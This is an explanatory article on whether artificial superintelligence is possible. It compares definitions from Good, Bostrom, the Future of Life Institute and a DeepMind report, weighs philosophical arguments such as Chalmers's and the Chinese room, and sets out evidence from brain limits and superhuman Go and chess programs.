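# Whether artificial superintelligence is possible, and why experts disagree

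## What superintelligence means, and four senses of "possible"

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) is a hypothetical artificial intelligence that far exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks, from mathematics and scientific research to planning and persuasion. Nobody has built one, but several leading AI companies want to. The expert predictions for when it will arrive that Live Science collected in *Artificial superintelligence (ASI)* range from "within this decade" to "never".

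Some of that spread is real disagreement about minds and machines, and some of it comes from how writers use two words. They use "superintelligence" for machines of quite different ability and "possible" for at least four different claims, so two people can seem to contradict each other about ASI while agreeing on every fact.

### Definitions from 1965 to 2026

The idea goes back to the early years of electronic computing. In 1951, Alan Turing, one of the founders of computer science, remarked, "If a machine can think, it might think more intelligently than we do" (quoted in Wilks, 2019, *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*).

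In 1965, the British statistician I. J. Good defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". The machine must therefore beat even the cleverest person by a wide margin at everything that person's intellect can do. Of these activities, Good singled out the design of machines, because a machine that excelled at it could design better machines in turn. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". *The Singularity*, Chalmers's philosophical study of what such a machine would lead to, begins from Good's article.

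The philosopher Nick Bostrom, who did much to popularize the word "superintelligence", has defined it more than once. *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom 1998) defines it as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field". The fields include social skills and wisdom as well as creative work in science. The definition leaves open whether the intellect is conscious and whether it is a digital computer, a network of computers, cultured brain tissue or something else. It excludes companies and the scientific community. They can do things that no individual can, but they are not intellects, and a single brain outdoes them in many fields. For example, nobody can hold a real-time conversation with the scientific community.

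In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, Bostrom defined a superintelligence differently, as any mind that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans" in nearly every field that people care about. He replaced "the best human brains" with "humans". This changes whether some machines qualify, as the example below shows.

The book also distinguishes three kinds of superintelligence, which the reading group's notes *Superintelligence 5* summarise. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, only faster. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects working together. A quality superintelligence can do intellectual work that humans in practice cannot, much as humans can do things that other animals cannot.

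A more recent definition comes from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies. In October 2025 it published the *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until it has public support and there is scientific consensus that it can be done safely. The call itself doesn't define superintelligence, but the paragraph of context above it describes systems that can "significantly outperform all humans on essentially all cognitive tasks". The institute's announcement, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), describes it more loosely as AI that outperforms all humans at "most" cognitive tasks. A machine that beat everyone at six tasks in ten and was hopeless at the other four would meet the announcement's wording but fall well short of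 the statement's.

### Narrow systems and AGI

All of these definitions require breadth, which existing superhuman programs lack. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, evaluated roughly 200 million positions a second, according to teaching material from the University of Notre Dame. Today's best chess programs are considerably stronger than any human player, but they are useless for diagnosing a patient or drafting a contract. So is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind program that predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins. Programs like these are narrow superhuman systems, meaning that they are better than any person at one kind of task. They are not, by themselves, evidence that a machine can be better than people at every kind of task.

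Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is as broad as superintelligence but less capable. Here it means AI that performs at about the level of a typical human on most cognitive tasks. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI, uses the term this way and specifies the median human. Other writers set the bar at expert level, so the meaning needs checking in each source.

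An AGI in this sense would have uneven abilities compared with humans. Genewein and colleagues point out that current models already outdo people in many ways and fall short mainly in generality, so the first system to reach the median on most tasks will be far above it on many of them. Progress may well stay uneven, or "jagged", after that. For a time, a machine could be superhuman at many things and still weaker than an ordinary adult at a few, and people will argue about what to call it.

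### The most demanding definition

Genewein and colleagues set a much higher bar for ASI than their predecessors did, requiring it to outperform large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. This avoids having to decide whether to compare an AI system with one person or with an organisation, which is hard because one system may run as millions of copies at once.

The DeepMind team then specifies that an ASI should reliably outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, a group roughly the size of an entire specialised research field or a large corporation. It should also finish sooner, perhaps in a tenth of the time or less. The team thus uses large companies, which Bostrom ruled out as candidates for superintelligence, as a benchmark that an ASI must beat.

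The experts in this comparison have only the technology and learning of 2010. The limit matters because people become more capable as their tools improve, so the standard for "better than humans" would otherwise keep rising. In the extreme case, humans without the limit could match an ASI at anything by building one and asking it.

Genewein and colleagues considered an alternative definition, under which a system counts as ASI once adding a large group of humans to it no longer improves its performance. They judged this bar to be even higher, potentially much higher, and kept the definition that compares the system with experts.

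Nobody can run that contest, and the DeepMind team offers it as a thought experiment to convey scale. They also say their thinking draws on a formal measure of intelligence, the Legg-Hutter score, without applying it literally. Max Tegmark, an MIT professor and president of the Future of Life Institute, made a larger comparison in the CBS News piece *Humans are "close to being outsmarted" by superintelligence, AI expert says*. He described AI that is smarter than all eight billion people together and said it "would certainly count", so less capable AI could count too.

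None of these definitions requires a machine that can do everything. Genewein and colleagues write that an ASI would be neither omniscient nor omnipotent, and would still be limited by physical law and by the mathematical difficulty of some problems. They also describe a theoretical maximum of intelligence that no computer can fully attain, but ASI lies somewhere below it. A proof that perfect intelligence is impossible would therefore not show that ASI is impossible.

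### One machine under four definitions

Imagine a machine that equals the best living specialist in every field and exceeds none of them. It proves theorems as well as the best mathematician and reads scans as well as the best radiologist. It works at human speed, and only one copy exists.

The machine easily qualifies as AGI, and many people would call it superintelligent simply because its range is wider than any person's has ever been. It fails Good's definition, though, because it only ties the world's best mathematician at mathematics, which is one of that person's intellectual activities. It also fails the Future of Life Institute's definition, since "all humans" includes the best person in each field. Bostrom's 1998 definition excludes it as well. His 2014 definition includes it if "humans" means typical people, whom the machine greatly exceeds in nearly every field, but not if it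 means the best ones. Genewein and colleagues consider almost exactly this case and place the machine between AGI and ASI, while granting that it is arguably a form of superintelligence.

Suppose the machine improves until it is far better than the best specialist in every field, but it is still a single copy and no match for a whole research community. It would then meet the definitions of superintelligence given by Good, Bostrom and the institute, but not the DeepMind team's.

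| Definition | What the machine has to beat | Equals the best expert in every field | Far better than the best expert in every field |
|---|---|---|---|
| Good, 1965 | Any person, in every intellectual activity | Fails | Passes |
| Bostrom's book, 2014 | "Humans", in virtually all domains of interest | Passes against typical people, fails against the best | Passes |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | All humans, on essentially all cognitive tasks | Fails | Passes |
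| Genewein and colleagues, 2026 | Tens of thousands of coordinated experts with ten years and 2010 technology | Fails | Fails |

Suppose someone runs fifty thousand copies of the original machine, which only equals the best experts, at ten times human speed. If the copies coordinate well, they could do in one year what fifty thousand top experts do in ten, and the DeepMind team explicitly allows a single ASI to consist of many instances. So a program that fails every strict definition as an individual might meet the strictest one as a group, though that would depend on the problem. *Superintelligence 5* notes that collective intelligence does best on tasks that divide into parts, and that communication between the parts adds overhead. Fifty thousand copies may not find a single deep idea any sooner than one copy running fast.

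### Four claims that "possible" can express

With a definition fixed, the statement "superintelligence is possible" can still mean any of the following.

1. Physics allows it.
2. A digital computer can realise it.
3. People can build it with resources that they could actually obtain.
4. Present methods lead to it.

Superintelligence is physically possible, or allowed by physics, if some arrangement of matter could think that well without breaking a law of nature. Physics does impose limits. Bostrom cites the Bekenstein bound, which caps the information that a given volume with a given amount of energy can hold. The claim is only that such limits lie well above the human brain, not that anyone could ever assemble the matter in the right way.

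The claim about digital computers is narrower, because it says that running a program would be enough. A person can believe that the brain is wholly physical and still reject this claim, because they think the brain uses some process that no program can reproduce. Bostrom's 1998 definition allows a superintelligence to be made of cultured brain tissue, so a proof that digital superintelligence is impossible would not rule out other artificial kinds.

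Feasibility is the claim that the necessary resources can be obtained. The right program might exist in the mathematical sense but need more computing power, energy, data or scientific insight than anyone can get. In 1998 Bostrom argued that the hardware was feasible. He estimated the processing power of the human brain at between 10<sup>14</sup> and 10<sup>17</sup> operations a second, when the fastest supercomputer could do 1.5 × 10<sup>12</sup>. The low figure was about 70 times what that machine could do and the high one nearly 70,000 times, but computers would reach both if they kept improving at their usual rate. He was clear that superintelligence also needs software, and an estimate of processing power can't show that anyone will know what program to run.

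In the last claim, "present methods" mainly means large neural networks that learn from huge amounts of data. The best known are large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Someone can doubt that these methods will produce superintelligence and still be confident that other methods will. Genewein and colleagues list four routes from AGI to ASI, one of which is a change of paradigm. They also say that the current paradigm may reach its "natural" limits by the end of this decade.

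For a digital machine, each claim on the list implies those above it. If present methods lead to ASI, then people can build it; if people can build it, a computer can realise it, and physics allows it. An optimist who says that ASI is coming on the present course therefore has to defend all four claims. Refuting a claim also refutes those below it, but not those above. A sound proof that no digital computer can think would refute the claim about computers and both claims below it, whereas showing that language models will stall would refute only the claim about present methods. A sceptic who wants to call ASI impossible has to refute a claim near the top of the list, but most sceptical arguments in the news are aimed at the bottom.

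The table sets one familiar sceptical claim against each.

| Sense of "possible" | A sceptical claim against it |
|---|---|
| Physics allows it | No human is highly capable across a wide range of tasks, so perhaps no single system can be; Live Science reports this as a common criticism |
| A digital computer can realise it | Human thought depends on quantum processes in the brain that no program can reproduce, a view associated with the physicist Roger Penrose and the anaesthetist Stuart Hameroff |
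| People can build it with obtainable resources | The computing resources would be prohibitive, another objection in Live Science |
| Present methods lead to it | Large language models will never amount to general intelligence, however large they grow |

The entry for physics is awkward because it cites no law of nature. Few sceptics claim that physics rules out a mind better than the human one. More often they doubt that "better at everything" is a property any single thing could have.

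When ASI might arrive is a separate question from whether it is possible. Good thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Irving John Good’s*). Nobody did, which counts against his sense of timing but has no bearing on whether physics or computers permit such a machine. Bostrom wrote in 1998 that studies of physical feasibility show at best what will happen if people want it to happen, and even then do not give the date. If governments enforced the prohibition that the Future of Life Institute calls for, a feasible machine might never exist, so even a forecast that ASI will never arrive is not a claim that it is impossible.

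## The argument that a machine could match a human mind

The usual argument for superintelligence starts with the more modest claim that a machine could match the human mind. That claim rests on an existence proof, which shows that something is possible by pointing to an actual example, in this case the human brain.

1. Human brains produce human-level intelligence.
2. Brains are physical systems.
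3. A computer can simulate any physical system, or at least reproduce what it does.
4. Therefore a machine with human-level intelligence is possible.

Hardly anyone denies that brains produce human intelligence, and most people in this debate accept that brains are physical. The argument depends mostly on the claim about computers, which is also the hardest to prove.

### Chalmers's two arguments

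The philosopher David Chalmers set out the argument carefully in a 2010 paper, and a symposium on the paper drew 26 contributions. He distinguishes three levels of intelligence. What he calls AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, which makes it close to AGI. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, exceeds that person's intelligence by at least as much as that person's exceeds a mouse's. He concludes that all three will exist, probably within centuries, unless something such as a nuclear war or a ban on the research prevents it.

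One of his arguments for the human-level step relies on brain emulation, by which he means simulating the brain's internal processes in enough detail to replicate approximate patterns of behaviour. Each of the argument's three premises has well-known opponents.

| Premise | Chalmers's support for it | Who denies it |
|---|---|---|
| The human brain is a machine | Every organ appears to consist of law-governed parts that interact in law-governed ways | J. R. Lucas, who argued from Gödel's theorem that humans are more sophisticated than any machine |
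| People will have the capacity to emulate it | A simulation can follow microphysical processes arbitrarily closely, and the science of biological machines keeps advancing | Hubert Dreyfus and Roger Penrose, who argued that no computational machine can emulate human thought |
| An emulation of it would be AI | It would behave approximately as a human does | John Searle and Ned Block, who argued that it might still lack a mind |

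Chalmers thinks that all of these objections fail, but his conclusion could hold even if Lucas, Penrose and Dreyfus were right, because it does not require the machine to be a conventional computer. Penrose believes that the brain uses quantum processes that no algorithm can reproduce, but he regards it as a mechanical system, so engineers might build a device that uses the same processes. Dreyfus denied that the brain follows rules for manipulating symbols, but he allowed that it might work by "subsymbolic" processes, such as those in networks of simple connected units. Today's neural networks are machines of that general kind.

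If Penrose is right and engineers build his quantum device, they will have made an artificial mind, but a digital computer still could not be one.

A dualist can resist even this reply by holding that something non-physical, which nobody can reproduce, influences what the brain does. Chalmers is sympathetic to some forms of dualism about consciousness. He sees little evidence for the strong form this objection needs, but he does not regard the matter as entirely settled.

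Chalmers's other argument starts from evolution. Evolution produced human-level intelligence without foresight, so people, who have foresight, should in principle be able to produce it much faster. A critic can answer that evolution needed an enormously complex history or enormous luck. Chalmers responds by adding to the premise that evolution did it "mechanically and nonmiraculously". This strengthens the inference, but a critic can still deny the premise.

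The point about luck deserves more weight than he gives it. Only intelligent creatures can ask how hard it was for intelligence to evolve, so they will always find that it evolved, even if it never does on nearly every planet where life begins. Human existence shows that intelligence can evolve, but it is little evidence of how easily that happens. The emulation argument avoids this weakness because anyone who copies a brain starts with one that is already intelligent.

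### Whether a brain proves enough

AI Impacts (2022), a research group that studies the future of AI, noticed a gap in the existence proof. No single brain performs every task as well as the best human at that task, so no brain shows that one system could. Perhaps a brain has room for the knowledge of only one career. A machine that could do every career would then have to store far more than a brain does, and might cost far more.

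The group closes the gap by treating all human brains as one system. Together, these brains can do any task as well as the most proficient human. Each additional task takes only one person's labour, although maintaining the whole system takes much more. A system with that range is therefore physically possible. Bostrom would not call humanity an intellect, but this matters little for questions about performance. A data centre that ran a separate specialist program for every job could do everything humanity does, whether or not people called it an intellect.

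AI Impacts argues that "superhuman AI" is possible, defining it as a set of systems that together reach human level on virtually all tasks and substantially surpass it on some. That is a much lower bar than ASI. The group distinguishes what physics permits from what people can bring about. For example, the water of Niagara Falls was in one exact configuration ten minutes ago, so that configuration is physically possible, but people may never be able to recreate it deliberately. The phrase "Niagara Falls ten minutes ago" identifies the configuration but doesn't specify where any of the drops were. Even with a full description, people would have to place the water with extraordinary precision, and chaotic motion would soon ruin the match.

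AI Impacts sees no sign that these difficulties apply to intelligence, and concludes that its physical possibility strongly suggests that people can build it. This is only partly convincing. Precision is a minor worry, because an intelligent machine need not match any brain particle for particle, and many different designs might work. The lack of a description is more serious, because "whatever a human brain does" names an ability without giving the program for it. In a note, AI Impacts mentions the similar case of a hash function, which scrambles an input into an output. Finding an input that produces a given output can be intractable.

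AI Impacts also offers some direct evidence, which it treats as weak support. AI programs already recognise images and write human-like language, so it would be somewhat surprising if reaching human level at those tasks required methods so different that they were out of reach. The support has grown since AI Impacts wrote this in August 2022, before the release of ChatGPT.

### The Church-Turing-Deutsch principle

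Chalmers relies on a version of the Church-Turing-Deutsch principle when he assumes that a simulation can follow physical processes as closely as anyone likes. The principle is the conjecture that a universal computer, which can run any program given enough memory and time, can simulate every finite physical system.

The principle takes part of its name from the Church-Turing thesis, an older and much narrower claim. In 1936 Alonzo Church and Alan Turing each proposed a precise account of what a person can calculate by following fixed rules with pencil and paper, and Turing soon proved the two accounts equivalent. The thesis is that they capture everything such a person could calculate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis*, Church's and Turing's arguments for it do not support claims about simulating physical systems.

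The claim about physics came half a century later, when Deutsch (1985) proposed in *Quantum theory, the Church-Turing principle and the universal quantum computer* that a universal computer "operating by finite means" can perfectly simulate every "finitely realizable physical system". By "perfectly" he meant that no experiment on the inputs and outputs could distinguish the simulation from the original. A digital computer cannot perfectly simulate a classical system, because the system has a continuum of possible states and the computer has only countably many possible inputs. Deutsch's solution was a universal quantum computer.

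Other writers relax the principle instead. Copeland and Shagrir (2019), in an article also titled *The Church-Turing Thesis*, discuss a version in which an ordinary universal computer can simulate every finite physical system to any specified degree of accuracy. This version is enough for the argument about brains, because an emulation might gradually diverge from what the original person would have said and still be just as intelligent.

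Nobody has proved the principle in either form. Deutsch offered it as an empirical claim with the same standing as the conservation of energy, which physicists test indirectly by checking whether well-confirmed theories obey it. Nielsen (2015) wrote in *The Physical Origin of Universal Computing* that one reason nobody had derived it from the laws of physics was that physicists do not yet have all the laws, because they do not know how to combine quantum mechanics with general relativity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls the relaxed version an open question. Copeland and Shagrir know of "not a shred of evidence" that even a stronger version is false in the actual universe, but they think it is much too early to assert that it is true.

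The possible counterexamples come from unusual physics. In 1981 Marian Pour-El and Ian Richards showed that a system obeying the familiar wave equation can start from conditions that a computer can calculate and then behave in a way that no computer can calculate. Nobody knows whether those starting conditions are physically possible. István Németi and his colleagues in Budapest designed a machine that would solve a problem beyond any ordinary computer by leaving one computer running on Earth while another travelled into a rotating black hole.

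If one of these cases turned out to be real, the general principle would be false, but the argument about brains might still hold, because it needs only the narrower claim that a computer can simulate brains, and human thinking does not depend on black holes. A critic has to either show that intelligence depends on an uncomputable process in the brain, as Penrose tried to do, or deny that the principle applies to systems as complex as the brain, as Jobst Landgrebe and Barry Smith do.

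The relaxed principle also sets no limit on time. A simulation that took a million years to compute one second of thought would satisfy it. Nielsen also requires the simulation to be efficient, so he allows the use of a quantum computer, because conventional machines are often hopelessly slow at simulating quantum processes. No principle about computers settles whether simulating a brain would need that much physical detail, because that depends on how brains work.

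### Matching the brain without copying it

Emulating the brain is only one route to human-level AI. Writers on AI often draw a comparison with flight. Engineers learned how a wing produces lift, then built aeroplanes with fixed wings and propellers instead of copying birds. Similarly, a machine might match the brain's abilities without sharing its mechanism, as chess programs already do for one game. Chalmers lists artificial evolution, machine learning and direct programming as alternatives to emulation, and considered only direct programming unlikely to succeed. Today's leading systems come from machine learning.

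The analogy with flight has limits. Anyone can see whether an aeroplane is in the air, and its designers could measure the force they needed to produce. Experts have no comparable agreement on how to tell whether a machine has reached human-level intelligence, or on what quantity its designers should increase. An airliner is also faster than any bird and carries far more, but it cannot land on a twig, feed itself or reproduce. If the analogy holds, intelligent machines would have similarly uneven abilities.

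Building a machine mind without copying the brain avoids doubts about simulating neurons. But it also gives up an important advantage of copying a brain accurately, which is knowing in advance that the design works.

### From human level upwards

Chalmers argues from AI to AI+ using what he calls an "extendible method" of making intelligent systems. People can easily improve such a method so that it produces more intelligent systems. If they use one to produce human-level AI, they will soon be able to improve the method, and the improved version will produce AI+.

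Some methods of creating human-level intelligence cannot be improved to surpass it. Biological reproduction creates human-level intelligence every day, but Chalmers observes that getting better at reproducing would not make the children geniuses. Brain emulation has a similar problem, because a better emulation is only more like the brain it copies. Emulation is therefore the surest route to human-level intelligence, but on its own it offers no way to exceed that level.

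Chalmers thinks emulation could still help. Researchers might modify emulated brains, study them to learn how thinking works, or run many of them quickly and set them to work on the problem. Chalmers does not count speed as intelligence, so running an emulation faster would not by itself make it AI+, though Bostrom would call it a speed superintelligence.

Machine learning looks much easier to extend, because researchers can improve the learning algorithm or train the system for longer. An opponent of the step to AI+ could claim that humans are already as intelligent as anything can be, that they occupy a local peak with no easy path to anything better, or that their ability to create intelligence runs out at exactly their own level. Chalmers grants that these are possible but finds them implausible. His last step, to AI++, depends on a separate claim about self-improvement, that AI+ systems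 will design better successors in turn.

### The Chinese room

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle described a man who knows no Chinese and sits in a room with a rulebook in English. People outside pass him questions in Chinese. He matches the shapes of the characters against the rulebook, copies out the characters it prescribes and passes them back. The rules are so good that the people outside take him for a fluent speaker, yet he understands none of the Chinese. Searle argued that a computer running a program likewise manipulates symbols by their form, and that this cannot be enough for understanding.

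A common reply is that the man is only one part of the system, and that the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the rulebook, and so become the whole system, and still understand nothing. Chalmers sides with Searle's critics. He holds that if a system duplicates the brain's internal computational structure as well as its outputs, it will also duplicate the important inner aspects of a mind.

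Whether superintelligence is possible does not depend on whether Searle is right, because his thought experiment assumes that the room answers well. If the rulebook also covered medicine and mathematics, and the room gave better answers than any living doctor or mathematician, Searle could still deny that anything in the room understood the answers, but he would have no reason to doubt that they were correct.

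Most definitions of superintelligence, including those of the Future of Life Institute and the DeepMind team, are based only on a system's answers. Chalmers also measures intelligence by behaviour for the purposes of his argument, and points out that systems with apparently superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not they were truly conscious or intelligent. Someone could read Good's phrase "intellectual activities" as requiring real understanding and refuse to call the room ultraintelligent, but its answers would still cure the same patients.

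Searle also remarked that a simulated rainstorm leaves nobody wet. That is true, but a simulated calculator really does add, and a proof written by a simulated mathematician can be just as valid as one written by a real mathematician.

One could instead object that a machine without understanding must eventually fail at hard enough questions. If true, that would count against superintelligence, but it doesn't follow from the Chinese room, where the answers never fail. It is a prediction about performance, so researchers can check it by testing what machines can do.

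### Whether intelligence has to be biological

*Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) attributes a stronger view to Searle and the philosopher Colin McGinn. On this view, intelligence emerges only from biological evolution, so something inherent in the biological process probably makes non-biological intelligence impossible.

Searle is the best-known philosopher associated with the view, though his own position was narrower. He thought that brains cause minds much as stomachs cause digestion, and that running a program does not give a machine the brain's causal powers. He accepted that an artificial machine with those powers could think. His concern was with understanding and consciousness, and he conceded in a 1992 passage, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that a digital computer can "demonstrably" simulate the operations of the brain. The encyclopedia objects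 to his reliance on the Church-Turing thesis, because whether a computer can simulate a brain depends on the laws of physics.

The stronger view, that intelligence itself requires biology, needs more support than the fact that every general intelligence known so far is biological. For centuries only living things could play chess, but chess turned out not to require life. A defender of this view has to name a feature of living things that a machine cannot have and show that intelligent performance depends on it. Metabolism and the need to stay alive might plausibly explain why animals have feelings, but it is much harder to see why proving a theorem would require either.

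Fisher and Severini also report Bostrom's reply that even if only biological systems can be intelligent, superintelligence might still arise through further evolution or deliberate modification of biology. Such minds would inherit biological limits, including slow neurons.

### Which senses of "possible" the argument reaches

Brains exist and are made of ordinary matter, so the argument easily establishes that physics allows a human-level machine. If its premise about computers is true, it also establishes that a digital computer can realise such a mind, but that premise remains a conjecture. The argument gives weaker support to the claim that people can build such a machine. Chalmers points to the steady progress of science and AI Impacts to the absence of any obvious obstacle, but neither calculates what building one would require. The argument does not address whether present methods could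 produce one, so it would be just as sound if neural networks stopped improving tomorrow.

The argument establishes less about superintelligence. The human brain shows only that matter can do what brains do, and neither any person nor humanity as a whole is an example of a single mind far better than the best human in every field. Even to show that physics allows such a mind, the argument also requires the premise that human brains are not already close to the best that matter can do.

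## Why human intelligence need not be the upper limit

The usual argument that something could think better than a human is that the human brain evolved under tight limits on size, energy and materials, and was selected for survival and reproduction, not for mathematics or science. A machine would not have most of those limits, so a mind better than the human one should be possible.

AI Impacts says it knows of no reason to expect that brains are near the limits of possible intelligence. It grants that people are close to the best possible performance on some tasks. They can play tic-tac-toe perfectly, and nothing could do much better than a person at choosing lunch from a menu, though a machine might do it faster or more cheaply. Go, however, leaves plenty of room above the human level. The group says it has not seen a careful accounting of how many tasks leave such room, so its argument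 rests on examples.

### Good enough for its setting

Natural selection favours traits that help an organism leave more descendants than its existing rivals. A mutation that made an animal better at geometry but also made it need more food would probably have died out. Every intermediate form also has to survive, so evolution can't scrap a working design and start again. In the human eye, for example, the nerve fibres run in front of the light-sensitive cells and leave a blind spot where they exit. An octopus's eye has no blind spot because its fibres run behind those cells.

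In his 2014 book, Bostrom argued that humans are probably closer to the least intelligent species that could build a technological civilisation than to the most intelligent species possible. Humans built such a civilisation soon, in evolutionary terms, after they became able to, so natural selection has had little time to improve their brains since. This is a good reason to doubt that evolution stopped at a maximum, but it does not show how much higher intelligence could go.

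### The limits on a biological brain

An adult human brain has a volume of about 1.3 litres. A newborn's is less than a third of that size, and its head must fit through the mother's pelvis. Biologists disagree about how much the pelvis limits brain size and how much the mother's energy supply does. A computer has neither limit and can fill a warehouse. Size alone may not add much intelligence, though. Jacob Cannell's essay *Brain Efficiency* gives the long-finned pilot whale about 37 billion neurons in its neocortex, the outer layer of the brain, compared with about 20 billion in a human.

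The brain runs on about 20 watts, or about 400 kilocalories a day. A review by Sharna Jamadar and her colleagues, described in Quanta Magazine's *How Much Energy Does It Take to Think* (2025), concluded that the brain uses only 5% more energy on effortful tasks than at rest, which is about one extra watt. A brain with twice the power would have needed another 400 kilocalories every day, even during a famine. A typical power plant produces about a gigawatt, enough for 50 million brains.

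Neurons are also slow, firing at most a few hundred times a second, while a modern processor's clock ticks about two billion times a second. Signals travel along the fastest nerve fibres at around 100 metres a second, so they need a millisecond to cross 10 centimetres of brain. Light covers 300 kilometres in that time. An electronic mind could therefore be as large as an office building and still pass signals from end to end thousands of times faster than a brain.

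A computer chip's clock ticks about ten million times faster than a neuron can fire, but a machine would not necessarily think ten million times faster. Each tick completes only one tiny step in each circuit, and the brain has billions of neurons working at once. Cannell points out that people recognise a complicated scene in 0.1 to 1 second, which leaves time for only a dozen to a hundred neural steps in a row.

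Psychologists usually estimate that people can hold only four to seven unrelated items in mind at once. Anyone who multiplies two four-digit numbers without paper soon reaches this limit. Even Cannell, who thinks the brain is highly efficient, calls the case that it is inefficient at multiplying large numbers "quite strong".

Human lives are short compared with the time learning takes. A scientist may need 25 years to reach the edge of a field and have 40 left to work there, and then a successor has to start from the beginning. Cannell estimates that a Go professional plays about 4,000 games a year, and that AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol in 2016, reached champion level after the equivalent of about 400,000 games. The professional would need a century to play that many. AlphaGo was able to get this much practice, although it also needed far more than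 a human champion does.

Speech is a slow way to share knowledge. At 150 words a minute, reading a 100,000-word book aloud takes about eleven hours. Cannell estimates that the brain's synapses, the connections between neurons, store up to 10<sup>15</sup> bits, and he counts a word as ten bits. By these figures, dictating the contents of one brain would take more than a million years. A data link carrying 100 gigabits a second would transfer them in under three hours. Most of what a brain stores is not worth dictating, but dictating even a thousandth of it would take more than a thousand years.

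Finally, people make predictable mistakes. Suppose one person in a thousand has a disease, and a test detects every case but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. Out of a thousand people, the test will pick out the one who is ill and about fifty who are not, so someone who tests positive has about a 2% chance of being ill. Many people, doctors included, put the chance at 95%. Nautilus' *A Reality Check on Superhuman AI* (2024) predicts that AI will soon outsmart people mainly because of such weaknesses, and describes the brain as slow and constantly mistaken. A program can do this calculation correctly every time, although one that learns from human writing may also pick up human mistakes.

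### What a digital mind gains

Genewein and colleagues list six advantages of digital over biological intelligence. They argue that all six grow with computing power, so faster computers help AI systems far more than they help people.

| Advantage | What it allows | How it grows with computing power |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | A language model can take in several books in seconds | Faster hardware reads and writes more each second, though acting on the world also takes sensors and machinery |
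| Processing speed | A program can think faster than a person | Engineers can speed up each chain of steps or run more chains side by side |
| Memory | Models have already memorised large parts of the internet | Larger memories hold more at once, and faster connections retrieve it sooner |
| Substrate independence | A program can move to another computer, perhaps while it is running | Every more powerful or more efficient computer offers an upgrade |
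| Lossless copying | A copy has the original's experience as well as its code | More computers can run more copies |
| Sharing of experience | One copy can learn from what another has done | More copies gather more experience, and faster links spread it |

Substrate independence fits the claim least well. A program either can move or it cannot, and what grows is the benefit of moving.

The largest practical difference between people and programs is that programs can be copied. Training a surgeon takes over a decade and produces one surgeon, who will retire, whereas a program trained once can run on as many computers as are available. An operator can also pause a copy, back it up or restart it later.

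Sharing experience works best between identical copies of a neural network. Such a network learns by making small corrections to its internal numbers, so copies can average their corrections and each learn from what all of them encountered. Learning from recordings is less reliable. Genewein and colleagues warn that watching someone else's decisions may not reveal what caused what. If a doctor gives a drug only to the sickest patients, an observer who doesn't know this may conclude that the drug kills people.

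The DeepMind team estimates that effective computing power, which accounts for better algorithms as well as more and faster chips, has grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, it would increase a thousandfold in three years, while human brains will not change noticeably. The team also names some disadvantages of digital machines. They have to convert signals to and from analogue form to interact with the physical world, and analogue computing could in principle use less energy.

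### Chess and Go ratings

These are reasons to expect that machines could surpass people. In board games they already have, and the Elo rating system gives a measure of the margin. It turns a difference in ratings into an expected score, where a win counts as 1 and a draw as a half:

*E* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>*D*/400</sup>)

Here *D* is the opponent's rating minus the player's. The best human chess players are rated a little above 2,800 and the strongest programs about 3,600, so *D* is about 800. Since 10<sup>800/400</sup> is 100, the human's expected score is 1/101 of a point per game, equivalent to two draws and 99 losses in 101 games. This estimate is rough because human ratings come from games between humans and program ratings from games between programs, so the two scales may not match.

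The gap between humans and machines is wider in Go. *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI* reports that no human has been rated above 3,900, while AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo, reached 5,185. With a gap of 1,285 points, the human would be expected to win about one game in 1,600.

Even the first superhuman Go programs played well below what was possible. Gobet and Sala (2019), in *How Artificial Intelligence Can Help Us Understand Human Creativity*, recount that AlphaGo Master beat Ke Jie, the world's top player, 3–0 in 2017. Ke Jie said after his defeat that "not a single human has touched the edge of the truth of Go". A few months later AlphaGo Zero, which had learned only by playing against itself, beat AlphaGo Master 89–11, which corresponds to a gap of about 360 Elo points.

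### Go players before and after AlphaGo

People have studied Go for many centuries, so professional play was a good candidate for a skill that humans had nearly perfected. In *Superhuman artificial intelligence can improve human decision-making by increasing novelty*, Shin, Kim and colleagues (2023) examined more than 5.8 million moves that professionals made between 1950 and 2021. For each position, they had KataGo, a freely available superhuman program, choose a move and estimate the chance of winning after that move and after the human's. They scored the human's move at 100 minus the difference in percentage points. If KataGo estimates a 55% chance of winning after its own move and 52% after the human's, the human's move scores 97.

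The scores hardly changed for 66 years, then rose sharply after AlphaGo's victory in 2016 and the release of other superhuman programs in 2017. *Computers and chess masters*, a review of how AI has changed elite play, reports a related study in which the average move improved by more than half a percentage point within a year of the first free program's release. The improvement levelled off at about two points within two years, and younger players gained the most.

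Players also left known sequences of moves earlier in the game, and the new moves they played were better than before. Shin and colleagues' figures imply that before 2016 a move nobody had tried in that sequence scored about 0.6 points lower, on average, than a familiar one, and that afterwards the difference was less than 0.1 points.

Memorising the programs' moves cannot explain all of this. The improvement also shows up in the roughly 60% of moves that differ from KataGo's choice. It continues through moves 21 to 50, and by move 21 practically every game has reached a sequence nobody has played before. There is also some evidence that the programs caused the improvement. *Computers and chess masters* describes a natural experiment in which players in the Korean Army, who had no access to the new software, did not improve significantly while their peers did.

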